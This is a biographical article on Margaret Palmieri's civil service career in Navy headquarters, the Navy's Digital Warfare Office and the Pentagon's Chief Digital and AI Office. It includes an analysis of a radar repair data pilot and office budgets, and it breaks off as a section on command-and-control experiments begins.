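# Margaret Palmieri's career in the US Navy's and the Pentagon's digital and AI offices

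## Education, early Navy posts and senior staff work

Margaret (Margie) Palmieri is a US civil servant who spent more than a decade at Navy headquarters, where she founded the Digital Warfare Office (DWO). The Navy set up the office in 2016 to improve its use of data. She then became the first deputy head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Defense Department's adoption of data, analytics and AI, and served from March 2022 to August 2025.

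The main source for the years before 2016 is *Margaret G. Palmieri* (2014), a one-page Navy biography updated in April 2014. It describes her duties but not their results, and the only career event it dates is a promotion in October 2013. Press reports cover her later posts. In the table, "undated" marks a post whose start or end date appears in neither the biography nor the press reports. Where the term of the officer she served narrows the possible dates, the table gives a range.

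| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| Undated | Presidential Management Fellow, US Navy |
| Undated | Several staff jobs at U.S. Fleet Forces Command, Norfolk, Virginia |
| Undated, within September 2007 to September 2011 | Director, Strategic Actions Group of the Chief of Naval Operations |
| Undated, before April 2014 | Deputy director, decision superiority, Navy headquarters |
| In post by April 2014; start and end undated | Director, integrated fires, Navy headquarters |
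| From 2016 to at least April 2018; end undated | Founder and director, Digital Warfare Office |
| Undated, within April 2018 to March 2022 | Director, action group of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Undated, within April 2018 to March 2022 | Special assistant to the Vice Chief of Naval Operations |
| March 2022 to August 2025 | Deputy chief digital and artificial intelligence officer |

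The order of the two posts she held before integrated fires is inferred from the biography, which places decision superiority closer to the 2014 job. The order of the two posts she held after the Digital Warfare Office is unknown.

### Rutgers and the way into the Navy

Palmieri has a bachelor's degree in political science and a master's degree in public policy, both from Rutgers University in New Jersey. Her biography doesn't say when she received either degree.

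Palmieri first entered the Navy as a Presidential Management Fellow. Rutgers's Bloustein School of Planning and Public Policy (2018) describes the fellowship as a highly selective, paid, two-year program for recent graduate students who want to work in a federal agency. The Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, sponsored the program. Fellows received leadership training and rotated among agencies, so it served as a fast track for future managers.

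Her next known employer was U.S. Fleet Forces Command in Norfolk, which prepares Navy forces for deployment. She worked there on strategic planning, fleet training, workforce issues, and "requirements and resources" (what equipment the fleet needs and what it will cost). The biography does not separate these jobs from the fellowship, so some may have been part of it.

### Navy headquarters and the senior civilian ranks

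From Norfolk, Palmieri moved to OPNAV, the headquarters staff of the Chief of Naval Operations (CNO). The CNO, the Navy's most senior officer, is responsible for making sure the Navy has the people, training and equipment it will need, and OPNAV does the planning and budgeting for this. The CNO does not direct ships in combat, which is the job of joint commanders who answer to the secretary of defense.

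OPNAV consists of directorates with numbers: N1 handles personnel, N4 logistics, and so on. In 2009 the Navy merged intelligence (N2) with communications and networks (N6) to form N2N6, the directorate where Palmieri held at least two posts. The Navy called its field "information dominance" until 2016 and has called it "information warfare" since. According to the U.S. Navy's science and technology objectives for the field, the CNO charged N2N6 with delivering three things:

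- assured command and control, which means communications that keep working under attack;
- battlespace awareness, which means knowing where everyone is and what they are likely to do;
- integrated fires, the area that Palmieri's division later handled.

A directorate like N2N6 decides what equipment, such as radars, the Navy should ask for and argues for the money in the annual budget. Separate organizations called systems commands then buy the equipment, and the fleet uses it. According to a description published by AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence, each N2N6 division concentrated on one set of capabilities and was led by an admiral or a senior civilian executive.

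That last detail explains how a civilian came to hold such a job. Three kinds of people work in the upper levels of the Pentagon. Military officers hold commissions, can command troops and usually change posts every two or three years. Political appointees, such as the secretary of the Navy, arrive with a president and normally leave when that president does. Career civil servants compete for their posts on merit, stay when the administration changes and hold much of a headquarters' institutional knowledge. They can run a division and supervise the officers in it, though they cannot command a ship.

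Palmieri joined the Defense Intelligence Senior Executive Service in October 2013. This service covers senior civilians in the Defense Department's intelligence work. It has its own legal basis but is equal in level to the Senior Executive Service, the top career rank in the federal civil service. Congress created the Senior Executive Service in 1978, and its members rank roughly level with generals and admirals. A limited share of its seats goes to political appointees. The biography does not link Palmieri's promotion to any particular accomplishment.

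Before she headed a division, Palmieri was deputy director of the Decision Superiority division, whose name refers to making faster and better-informed decisions than the opponent. It covered command and control together with intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, from national strategy down to a single engagement. The trade outlet GovConWire also listed this post, along with the fellowship and integrated fires, in *Margaret Palmieri Named DOD Deputy Chief Digital and AI Officer*.

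### Integrated fires

By April 2014 Palmieri was director of integrated fires. Her division managed "investments, training and policy" for the Navy's capabilities in this area, including electronic warfare, cyber operations and targeting.

"Fires" is the military word for using a weapon, or something that works like a weapon, on a target. *Kinetic* fires, such as missiles and shells, do their damage by physical impact or explosion. Jamming a radar or breaking into an enemy's network is a *non-kinetic* fire, and the U.S. Navy also put directed energy weapons, such as lasers, in this group. In its strategy for 2013–2017, the Navy made integrating the two kinds one of five major goals. In March 2013 it published a longer plan, the *Information Dominance Roadmap, 2013–2028*, with a full chapter on how this was supposed to work.

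The roadmap's central idea is the kill chain, the series of steps in attacking a target: finding it, identifying it, tracking it, passing its position to a weapon, firing, and checking the result. If any step fails, the attack fails. By the U.S. Navy's (2013) definition, integrated fires "coordinates all elements within the blue kill chain and disrupts red kill chains", where blue is the US side and red is the enemy. These two tasks use much of the same equipment.

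Warships have traditionally fired at targets their own radar can detect, but the curve of the earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. The remedy is to let any sensor guide any weapon. In a scheme called Naval Integrated Fire Control – Counter Air, a radar aircraft detects the incoming missile and sends its track over a data link to a ship, which launches an interceptor while the missile is still below the ship's horizon. The Navy also wanted weapons that stay on the network after launch. It planned to field early examples by 2019, including versions of a glide weapon and a small bomb, and hoped that later ones would share sensor data with each other and report back from inside defended areas. Software would help the commander pick a weapon for each target. This part of the roadmap includes "artificial intelligence algorithms" as one line in a long list of technologies still to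 be developed.

The red half works on the same chain from the other end. An enemy who wants to sink a carrier must find it first, and the Navy preferred to break the chain there, well before a launch. Several tools bear on this:

- Electronic warfare can jam the enemy's sensors or feed them false signals, and decoys can give them the wrong ship to look at.
- Emission control, which means switching off or limiting one's own radars and radios, leaves the enemy less to detect.
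- Cyber operations can confuse enemy planning or, in the most ambitious version, disable a missile before it leaves its launcher.

In the roadmap, the Navy also sought the ability to use cyber operations to target an adversary's electric power and transportation systems, and to take over an enemy weapon's control system in flight and turn the weapon on its owner.

One passage shows most clearly why the Navy wanted a single plan for all of this. US forces would combine cyber operations, decoys, false signals and stealth with sensors that only listen, because none of these tools could find and destroy an enemy radar alone. An enemy that could not find US forces by quiet means would have to switch on its active radars. The listening sensors would then locate the radars by their transmissions and pass the location to a missile, which would destroy them.

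The Navy also expected commanders to prefer non-kinetic fires where an explosion would put too many bystanders at risk, where missiles were scarce, or where an untraceable attack had an advantage.

Some of the obstacles were technical. Commercial users and legislators wanted more of the radio spectrum for civilian use, and the Navy lacked good tools for seeing who was transmitting what, and where. Others were bureaucratic. The Navy admitted that it had a limited understanding of cyber effects and of cyber authorities, the legal question of who may order a cyber attack. It also named "cultural and security barriers" between the communities that would have to cooperate. A planner, for example, cannot time a missile strike around a cyber operation that is too secret for the planner to know about. Investment alone would not fix that, which may be part of why Palmieri's division was responsible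 for training and policy as well as investment.

How much she contributed to this is unclear. Rear Admiral William Leigher, the Navy's director of warfare integration, signed the roadmap seven months before her promotion, and her biography does not credit her with writing it. The roadmap was also a plan, and much of it listed things the Navy did not yet have. Some of the near-term part did reach the fleet. The carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts deployed with the new fire-control scheme in March 2015. That followed years of work by program offices, contractors and crews, and a headquarters division would have contributed to funding and policy at most.

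### On the personal staffs of senior officers

In three of her posts, Palmieri worked directly for one very senior officer and had no portfolio of weapons or networks.

Most top commanders keep a small team outside the regular directorates, usually called a "commander's action group". Thomas Galvin, who spent ten years in such jobs, wrote a guide for newcomers, *Assignment* (2015), in the US Army's journal *Military Review*. He warned that their duty description would probably be "broad and vague". The team handles the commander's routine need for information and whatever else comes up, and its shape depends on the commander's habits. Much of the work involves informally persuading other offices to agree. Many members are officers who stay a year or less before their next assignment.

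Of Palmieri's three posts, only the first has a published list of duties. As director of the CNO's Strategic Actions Group under Admiral Gary Roughead, the 29th CNO, she was responsible for strategic planning, research, engagement planning (whom the admiral should meet and why) and preparing him to testify before congressional committees. Roughead was CNO from September 2007 to September 2011, so she was at headquarters by 2011 at the latest. This fits DefenseScoop's *Longtime CDAO deputy Margie Palmieri poised to depart defense AI hub*, which reported that she had spent "more than a decade" there.

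Palmieri held two staff posts after the Digital Warfare Office. Announcing her appointment as deputy for its new digital and AI office in March 2022, the Pentagon said she had "most recently" been special assistant to the Vice Chief of Naval Operations and director of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's action group. The press release, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon names Navy's Palmieri as deputy for new digital and AI office*, gave no dates and did not name the Vice Chief or the Chairman.

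The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the highest-ranking officer in the US military and the principal military adviser to the president, the secretary of defense and the National Security Council. The chairman advises and does not command forces, so the staff that prepares the chairman's remarks and meetings is close to the center of the job. The post also took Palmieri out of the Navy's own hierarchy, since the chairman speaks for all the services. She was still running the Digital Warfare Office in April 2018, so the chairman she worked for was either General Joseph Dunford or his successor, General Mark Milley, whose term began on October 1, 2019, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *General Mark Alexander Milley*. Milley is more likely, because he held the office for most of the period in question and the release described the post as recent.

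The Vice Chief of Naval Operations is the Navy's second most senior officer and handles much of the daily running of the headquarters. Palmieri's duties there are unclear because "special assistant" can mean a lone adviser with one project, but Galvin notes that ordinary members of an action group may carry the same title. If she went straight from this job to the CDAO, the vice chief was Admiral William Lescher. He took office in May 2020, according to his U.S. Navy biography, and handed over to Admiral Lisa Franchetti on September 2, 2022, according to the U.S. Navy's *Vice Chief of Naval Operations changes office* (2022). If Palmieri's time in the chairman's action group came last, she could have worked for one of Lescher's predecessors.

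## The Navy's Digital Warfare Office

Admiral John Richardson, then Chief of Naval Operations, set up the Digital Warfare Office in 2016. The Navy was collecting large amounts of data but, according to *Demonstration of Sensor Data Integration Across Naval Aviation Maintenance* (Jolodosky and Zolotov, 2018), often left it unused or failed to share it between organizations. The office's job was to change that across the service.

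Richardson gave a broader reason in June 2017, in remarks that appear in C4ISRNET's *It's imperative the Navy speeds up to keep up* (2017). He argued that sensors were now everywhere, so the advantage would go to the side that made sense of the information first. He called this an "era of competition for decision". In 2018 he also tried to address the problem by discussing an outside study of data and decision speed with the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. The full report is restricted, but the National Academies published a short version, *Leveraging Commercial and Other Innovation for Future U.S. Navy Data Warfare Needs* (2020).

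The office belonged to N2N6, the directorate where Palmieri had run integrated fires. It was overseen by Vice Admiral Jan Tighe, who had taken over the directorate in July 2016, according to the U.S. Navy's *Vice Adm. Tighe Takes Charge of Information Warfare, Naval Intelligence* (2016). Tighe wanted people to spend less time looking for data, as Adams reported in *Navy Creates Digital Warfare Office to Promote Data Use* (2017). Machines would gather and analyze the data, then present the results to decision-makers. The Navy's approach was similar to that of Task Force Cyber Awakening, a 2014 project that had built cybersecurity into all of the service's processes.

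When the Pentagon appointed Palmieri to the CDAO in 2022, it said in an announcement quoted by Breaking Defense that she had "founded and directed" the Digital Warfare Office and led digital strategy and pilot projects. Richardson established the office and Tighe oversaw it, so "founded" most likely means that Palmieri built it up as its first director.

While director, Palmieri spoke at least twice at Sea-Air-Space, a large annual naval exposition near Washington. In April 2017 she spoke about "the business of digitizing the Navy", according to the caption in *SAS 2017 Day 3* (2017) from DVIDS, the military's media service. The Navy photographer Jennings (2018) recorded her addressing the exposition's panel on artificial intelligence in April 2018. Neither caption quotes her, so her remarks to the AI panel are unknown.

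The captions give her title as "Director, Digital Warfare Office" in 2017 and "director, Navy Digital Warfare" in 2018. Neither the captions nor the 2022 announcement calls her the Navy's chief digital officer. The Navy placed two officials with similar titles, a chief data officer and a chief digital innovation officer, under the Navy Department's chief information officer, and Inside Defense identified Patrick O'Connell as the service's chief digital transformation officer.

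### Models and data standards

Much of the office's early budget went to model-based systems engineering, a way of designing complicated equipment. Before the Navy buys a radar or a missile, it specifies what the equipment must do. Engineers traditionally write these requirements in documents, usually a separate set for each program. Both sets can look fine even though the radar and the missile won't be able to exchange data, and the mismatch may become apparent only after contractors have built them.

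Model-based systems engineering uses a linked computer model for much of what those documents do. The model describes each system, the tasks it performs, the data it sends and receives, and the missions that depend on it. An engineer who changes the format of a radar's output can trace which other systems the change will affect.

The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) sets out how the office planned to use the method:

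1. A team for each type of threat, such as submarines or aircraft, would model the relevant missions and divide the tasks among the Navy's systems. Each team would include modelers, fleet representatives and people from the programs concerned.
2. The team would write a "data technical baseline", a set of common rules on interfaces, protocols, content and information quality.
3. Each program would get a profile containing the rules that applied to it.
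4. The systems commands would check programs against their profiles at the formal reviews that programs must pass.

The teams would work in stages, generally starting with a pilot, then moving to command and control, sensors, weapons and finally logistics. The Navy expected to finish these stages for undersea warfare around the end of 2021.

This work continued to address a problem from Palmieri's previous job. For any sensor to guide any weapon, both must describe a target in the same way. In its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), the U.S. Navy requested $2 million for a project that included a Track Data Standard, a single message format that would work across several data links. The money would also pay for models of how long-range weapons perform, for use in mission planning.

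The office had limited power to enforce any of this. The Navy described it as a "non-acquisition effort", meaning that it informed decisions about equipment but did not buy any. The systems commands did the checking. It is also hard to tell whether the method worked. In 2018 the Navy measured success by whether headquarters developed the requirements, models and architectures it had planned, which would not show whether ships and aircraft exchanged data better. A year later the Navy entered "N/A" under performance metrics.

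### The radar repair pilot

The office's first pilot concerned the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet, a carrier-based fighter. Only about 40 percent of the Navy's Super Hornets could carry out their missions. In 2016 one in five strike fighter pilots did not fly the 11 hours a month that the Navy considered the minimum for safety. Richardson asked the office for a digital solution, and the office consulted CNA, a research center that works closely with the Navy. CNA both proposed the pilot and later evaluated it.

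When something fails in flight, a Super Hornet's sensors record a fault code, known as built-in-test data. After landing, the pilot loads the codes into Boeing software that translates them into readable text, and fills in a form about the problem. The squadron's mechanics use both to find the fault. If the repair is too difficult for them, they send the broken component to a Fleet Readiness Center, which has an intermediate-level repair shop. Before the pilot project, they sent the form with the component, but not the codes.

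Technicians at the shop therefore had to diagnose the part without them. They connected it to a test bench, which runs a fixed series of tests and stops at the first failure. That failure may be only a symptom of the real problem, so the technicians may replace something, test again and find another failure. In more than 10 percent of cases the bench detected no failure, and the shop sent the part back unrepaired. Technicians solved fewer than half of problems on the first attempt. In earlier CNA work on Super Hornet components, first-attempt repairs took 20 days on average, and a third attempt added about 100 days.

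The pilot began on July 10, 2017, at the Fleet Readiness Center in Oceana, Virginia. It covered APG-65 and APG-73 radars from five squadrons and changed the procedure in three ways:

- The squadron printed out the codes and sent them with the part and the form. CNA would have preferred an electronic transfer but lacked the time and resources.
- A technician at the shop typed the codes into a spreadsheet tool, which listed the subcomponents most likely to be at fault.
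- The technician considered this list alongside the bench results and chose a repair plan.

Technicians could still ignore the codes. They trusted some immediately, such as code 104 on the APG-73, which always points to the transmitter's low-voltage circuits. They checked others by having the squadron put the part back on an aircraft and test it. The tool was an Excel macro, so this was mainly a test of data sharing rather than AI.

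Jolodosky and Zolotov compared the pilot with radar repairs from the first half of 2017:

| Average per repair | Before the pilot (213 repairs) | All tagged pilot repairs (70) | Pilot repairs where notes mentioned the codes (39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair time, days | 18.38 | 12.5 | 10.17 |
| Rounds of parts orders | 1.73 | 1.51 | 1.15 |
| Parts ordered | 5.39 | 4.29 | 3.05 |
| Hours of active maintenance | 21.88 | 23.93 | 17.76 |
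| Labor hours, all workers | 53.73 | 64.03 | 43.47 |

CNA's main result was the 45 percent drop in repair time, from 18.38 days to 10.17. Repair time runs from the part's arrival at the shop to the completion of the repair, including time on the shelf. The drop came from having fewer very slow repairs. All 39 repairs took less than 50 days, while many earlier ones took more than 90.

### How much did the codes help?

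The 39 repairs were those left after two rounds of exclusions. Three of the shop's five high-power test benches were out of service, which delayed work on transmitters and power supplies, so CNA first removed repairs of those components from both groups. This cut the pilot from 112 repairs to 70 and the baseline from 350 to 213. The exclusion was reasonable because it treated both groups alike.

The second round applied only to the pilot. CNA read the technicians' notes and kept the repairs where they showed that the right codes had been available. In the rejected cases, the squadron had sent a broken receiver with codes for a transmitter, or the technician had not used the codes or had not mentioned them. This selection suits a test of whether correct codes help a technician who has them. It is less useful for deciding whether to adopt the procedure, because wrong printouts and skeptical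 technicians would also occur in normal use. Across all 70 repairs, the time still fell by 32 percent, but labor hours rose by 19 percent. Jolodosky and Zolotov could not explain the increase.

The table's figures imply that the 31 rejected repairs took about 15.4 days and 90 labor hours on average. They needed far more labor than the earlier repairs, so the selection may have left CNA with easier jobs. They were also finished three days faster than the earlier repairs, even though the notes gave no clear sign that the codes had helped. Some technicians may have used the codes without recording it, something else may have been speeding up the shop, or, with only 31 repairs, the difference may be due to chance.

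To test whether the improvement could be due to chance, CNA had a computer pick 39 consecutive repairs from the earlier 213 and average their repair times, then repeat this a million times. It used consecutive repairs because repair times varied over the year. In 4 percent of the draws, the average was 10.17 days or less. CNA described this as 96 percent confidence in the improvement, which is misleading because the 4 percent is the chance of an average that low if the pilot repairs were like any ordinary run of earlier repairs, not the chance that the codes made no difference.

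The million draws may also make the test look stronger than it is. A list of 213 repairs contains only 175 different runs of 39, so 4 percent is about seven runs. Most runs overlap heavily, so those seven could all come from one good period at the shop. Each run also included every eligible repair in its period, while CNA had selected the 39 pilot repairs from a larger group and did not report the same test for all 70.

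The before-and-after design is also a problem, because staffing, the supply of spare parts or the attention of the analysts could have changed in the summer of 2017 and affected repair times. CNA's database covered all radar repairs at Oceana until mid-November, but CNA mainly compared the pilot's parts with parts that arrived before the pilot, rather than with other parts from the same months.

The end date of data collection may also have affected the averages, because a repair's duration can't be calculated until the repair is finished. Parts that arrived in the fall had only weeks to be repaired before that date, compared with months for parts that arrived in the spring, so some of the slowest pilot repairs could be missing.

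CNA acknowledged that the sample was small, the pilot short and the training minimal. It recommended another trial of at least six months at a different center, with proper training, on a system that grounded more aircraft, such as generator control units. It also warned that wider use would require secure electronic transfer, better diagnostic tools, more storage and computing, and contracts that gave the Navy rights to the sensor data. The codes probably helped with some repairs, but 32 percent is a better estimate than 45 percent for the whole procedure, and even that may partly reflect other causes.

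### The later recovery of the Super Hornet fleet

In 2018 Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered the services to make 80 percent of their fighters mission capable within about a year. The Navy met the target, but there is no evidence that the radar pilot contributed.

CNA's *Performance to Plan* describes a separate project that used maintenance, supply and personnel data to forecast how many Super Hornets would be available. The two most important factors were the number of ready spares from the two major Fleet Readiness Centers and the number of mechanics in the squadrons. The model predicted that matching the Navy's best past performance on both would still leave availability well short of 80 percent. The Navy then reformed its maintenance process using practices from commercial airlines.

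Vice Admiral DeWolfe Miller, who commanded Naval Air Forces, gave a similar explanation to USNI News (2020), crediting data-driven reforms at every level of maintenance. His command had its own analytics group, which began work informally in the spring of 2018. The radar pilot project did address a real bottleneck, since repair shops like Oceana's were very important to the recovery, but neither account mentions the project, the Digital Warfare Office, or sending fault codes to repair shops.

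### Budget and Project Harbinger

In fiscal 2018, the office had $14.5 million for research and development, which came from the budgets of three systems commands. For 2019, the Navy gave it its own budget line and requested $26.7 million. Contractors would do much of the work, with $4.0 million for Vencore and $3.4 million for SAIC.

Congress cut the request to $20 million. The U.S. Navy recorded the reason as "unjustified request" and gave no further explanation. The entire cut came from one of the request's three parts, support from the systems commands and program offices, which dropped from $7.8 million to $1.1 million. The office depended on those organizations to apply its standards.

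The Navy nevertheless requested $50.1 million for 2020. Half of this, $25 million, was for AI:

- $15 million for software to help the U.S. Pacific Fleet plan and carry out operations. The office would clean and combine existing Navy data for this purpose.
- $8 million for Project Harbinger, which applied AI to acoustic data from submarines.
- $2 million for a team to develop a data strategy covering all naval sensors. The Navy admitted that this expertise "does not currently exist" in the department.

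Harbinger had begun under the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, the Pentagon group better known as Project Maven, which provided $5.2 million in 2019. A submarine finds other vessels mainly by listening, and someone has to identify the many sounds its sonar picks up. The Navy did not describe Harbinger's algorithms in detail, but the budget included $1.5 million for labeling data, which usually means that people mark examples for software to learn from. Another $3.6 million would pay for algorithms and computing, $1.2 million for integrating the algorithms, and only $0.3 million for getting the system to the fleet.

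The office worked on Harbinger with the submarine force and its warfare development center. By March 2019 it had tested the system on a Virginia-class attack submarine, but the Navy did not give the results. Palmieri's last documented appearance as director was almost a year earlier, so it is unclear whether she or a successor oversaw the test and the 2020 request.

The office's budget line received $35.6 million in 2020, $14.6 million less than the Navy requested, according to HigherGov's *Digital Warfare Office*, a table compiled from federal budget data. Congress may have enacted a different amount, because the Pentagon can move money during the year. The total also does not show which projects lost funding.

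| Fiscal year | Navy request or projection, $ million | Actual, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 26.7 (request) | 19.2 |
| 2020 | 50.1 (request) | 35.6 |
| 2021 | 55.7 (projection from March 2019) | 34.9 |
| 2022 | 46.1 (projection from March 2019) | 45.0 |
| 2023 | 41.5 (projection from March 2019) | 161.7 |

By 2023 the budget line also covered other projects, including a datalink radio that lets weapons communicate with ships and aircraft after launch. The jump that year therefore does not mean the office itself had quadrupled in size.

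### What became of the office

Palmieri left the office between April 2018 and March 2022. HigherGov still lists a "Digital Warfare Office" budget line for 2026, with a request of $151.3 million, though a budget line can keep its name after an office has changed or closed.

The Navy abolished N2N6, the Digital Warfare Office's parent directorate, effective May 4, 2026, and spread its responsibilities across the headquarters, according to the U.S. Navy's *Realignment of OPNAV N2N6 Responsibilities* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) reported that three new organizations would support the directorate's information warfare functions. It is unclear whether the Digital Warfare Office was still operating by then. The U.S. Navy credits the Department of the Navy's Chief Data and AI Officer with leading work on its 2026 data and AI strategy.

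## Deputy head of the Pentagon's AI office, 2022 to 2025

On March 10, 2022, the Pentagon announced that Palmieri would be the deputy head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had ordered the office's creation in December 2021, and it had opened on February 1, 2022, under an acting head who already had another full-time job.

### The merger

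Hicks set out the plan in two memos, which appear together in the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). The first memo covered three organizations, and the second added Advana:

- The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which dated from 2018, was the Pentagon's central AI office. It helped the armed services adopt AI and had its own authority to make purchases.
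- The Defense Digital Service was a small team of software specialists, many of them from private companies, who worked on urgent technical problems.
- The Office of the Chief Data Officer set rules for managing and sharing data across the department.
- Advana was a data platform in the office of the comptroller, the Pentagon's chief financial officer. It brought together records from many separate systems.

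John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became the office's acting head. He told reporters that the merger would give the department "end-to-end" cohesion, from collecting data to analyzing it, according to The Watch's *U.S. Defense Department moves closer to digital cohesion*.

The head of the new office reported to Hicks, and through her to the secretary of defense. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2020 required the chief data officer to report through the chief information officer, so Hicks could transfer the data officer's staff to the new office but not the reporting line. She told the new office to draft a change to the law.

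In a third memo, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), Hicks divided the work between the CDAO and older offices. The chief information officer kept cybersecurity, networks and cloud computing. The undersecretary for research and engineering led AI policy for basic research and early prototypes, and the CDAO took over once a prototype was ready for operational use. The comptroller still had to get the department through its financial audit, using data from Advana. The undersecretary for personnel kept hiring policy and training. The CDAO would be an "advocate" for digital staff until the office settled on a larger role.

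The CDAO was still much more powerful than Palmieri's Navy office had been. It could buy technology, obtain any data in the department and request waivers from department rules. But like the Navy office, it relied on other organizations to use what it produced.

Hicks wanted a draft charter by June 1, 2022. The Pentagon did not issue the charter, *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (Department of Defense, 2024), until November 18, 2024, so the office worked from the 2022 memos for most of Palmieri's time there. Under the charter, the head of the office reported directly to the secretary of defense and also served as chief data officer.

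### Appointment and first team

Sherman said he chose Palmieri partly for her record of building teams that solved hard technical and operational problems. He also said her knowledge of the department and her relationships there would help the office cut "through the bureaucracy to get things done", Breaking Defense reported.

He described the first executive team as "led by Ms. Palmieri". It had five other members:

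| Member | Post |
|---|---|
| Lieutenant General Mike Groen | Senior military adviser; also director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
| Dan Folliard | Chief operating officer |
| Clark Cully | Deputy for policy |
| Greg Little | Deputy for enterprise capabilities |
| Katie Olson | Deputy for digital services |

Palmieri was second-in-command of the whole office, a post the Pentagon later called principal deputy. Cully, Little and Olson also had "deputy" in their titles, but each for only one area.

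The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that the office held its first town hall, with staff from all four organizations, around the time of her appointment. The office declared itself fully operational on June 1, less than three months later. Much of the basic design predated her appointment, since Hicks had asked an adviser, James Mitre, to deliver an implementation plan by January 15. Palmieri's contribution would have been to help turn that plan into a working office.

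### Deputy and acting head

Palmieri served under four heads of the office and ran it herself between the third and the fourth.

| Head of the office | Dates | Palmieri's role |
|---|---|---|
| John Sherman (acting) | From February 1, 2022, until Martell took over | Deputy from March 2022 |
| Craig Martell | Chosen in April 2022; left in April 2024 | Deputy |
| Radha Plumb | April 2024 to mid-January 2025 | Deputy |
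| Margaret Palmieri (acting) | Mid-January to about April 21, 2025 | Acting head |
| Douglas Matty | From about April 21, 2025 | Deputy until August 2025 |

Neither the 2022 memos nor the charter describes the deputy's duties. The charter mentions the post only in placing it under the head's authority. How the job worked in practice probably depended on who was in charge.

Sherman was still the chief information officer, so he probably left much of the daily work to Palmieri. Martell came from the ride-hailing company Lyft, where he ran machine learning. He had taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, but most of his recent experience was in technology companies, and Palmieri knew the Pentagon far better. In DefenseScoop's *Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first-ever Chief Digital and AI Officer, to depart*, Martell described his task as giving the office a strategy, plans to carry it out and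 a suitable structure.

Plumb moved to the CDAO from a senior Pentagon acquisition post. She paused many activities while she reviewed the office, and said in DefenseScoop's *CDAO, the Pentagon's AI-accelerating office, undergoing restructuring before presidential transition* that she had "pulled a lot of authorities up to" herself. That may have left her deputies less freedom to make decisions, though she did not say whose authorities she had taken.

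Plumb's reorganization was due to take full effect by January 6, 2025, about a week before she left. It created a directorate for tools that were ready for wide use, including Advana. Two smaller teams, one for command and control and one for generative AI, would test new tools and hand over the successful ones. Palmieri therefore took charge just after the office changed its structure, as the government changed hands. The Department of Defense's *CDAO Organizational Structure* (2025), a chart dated February 13, shows the new directorate and both teams, so Palmieri had kept Plumb's main changes a month into the job.

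On Friday, April 18, Palmieri emailed senior officials to announce that Matty, who had founded the Army's AI Integration Center, would take over on Monday. She welcomed having "appointed leadership at the helm of CDAO so early in the administration". There had been questions about the office's future since Plumb's departure, according to DefenseScoop's *Former Army AI leader tapped as Pentagon's next CDAO* (2025).

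DefenseScoop also reported that Palmieri had been acting head "multiple times", but the other occasions are undated. They were probably short, because Sherman was to stay until the Pentagon appointed a permanent head, and Plumb took over the same month Martell left.

### Her part in the office's work

When Palmieri left, a defense official praised the "incredible groundwork" she had laid. DefenseScoop and MeriTalk credited her with helping to shape the Pentagon's AI strategy, AI policy and digital infrastructure. Their descriptions closely match Hicks's 2022 definition of the whole office's job, which included "strategy development and policy formulation" and "enabling digital infrastructure and services", so such praise is weak evidence of what Palmieri herself did.

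The table separates the work she is documented as doing from the office's general output. Much of the evidence is speeches, which show what she promoted but not what she designed.

| Program or policy | What the office did | Palmieri's documented part |
|---|---|---|
| Merger of the four organizations | Became fully operational in June 2022 | Led the first executive team |
| AI and Data Acceleration initiative | Placed data specialists in the combatant commands | Described its results in 2023 |
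| Task Force Lima | Studied uses of generative AI from August 2023 to December 2024 | Gave a progress report in 2023 |
| Responsible AI toolkit | Shared it with the department and foreign partners in 2023 | Said that it would soon be public |
| Data, Analytics, and AI Adoption Strategy | Published it in November 2023 | General credit for work on AI strategy |
| Global Information Dominance Experiments | Relaunched them by January 2023 | None |
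| AI Rapid Capabilities Cell | Set it up in December 2024 | Ran the office during the cell's early months |

Palmieri described several of these programs at the Intel Public Sector Summit in November 2023, as reported in Nextgov's *Pentagon initiative shows AI helps leaders decide in a 'data-driven way'* (2023). She gave most credit to the AI and Data Acceleration initiative, which began in 2021, before the CDAO existed. It put specialists in each of the 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a particular function. Staff there had been reading information from one system and typing it into another, which her office called "swivel chair" work. Palmieri said the initiative had digitized such processes and helped commanders make better decisions. The article contains no measurements of either improvement.

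When parts of the Pentagon asked for AI, Palmieri said, her office found that "just basic analytics can bring a huge value". The data was a bigger obstacle. The Pentagon had more than 4,000 data systems, and someone had to find out what each one contained, get access to it and combine it with others. She called this "really boring and tedious, but essential work". She had done similar work at the Digital Warfare Office.

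Martell had the same priorities. He promoted a "hierarchy of needs" in which good data comes first and AI comes last, and the 2023 strategy put data quality at its base. DefenseScoop attributes the model to him, so Palmieri's speech is better evidence that she supported the policy than that she wrote it. Both also used the phrase "from the boardroom to the battlefield", Palmieri when speaking about AI and Martell (2024) when describing the office's mission in a written statement to Congress.

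The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended that the Pentagon's future AI strategies include all the elements of a comprehensive strategy. GAO marked the recommendation as implemented after the Pentagon's AI office published its 2023 strategy.

Palmieri reported that Task Force Lima had collected more than 180 possible uses for generative AI in its first few months. Plumb closed the task force in December 2024 and said that one of its main findings was the need to identify useful tools faster and get them into wider use. Its replacement, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, would have a small team to run pilots and another to expand the successful ones.

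Palmieri also said that the Pentagon's most successful AI projects were those in which users could mark answers as right or wrong and then adjust the model. She presented this feedback process as part of a cautious approach to AI, along with the department's 2020 ethical principles and its 2022 plan for applying them.

### Criticism of the command-and-control experiments

The office's largest military effort was its work on Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services and with allies. Palmieri had worked on a much smaller version of this problem in integrated fires.

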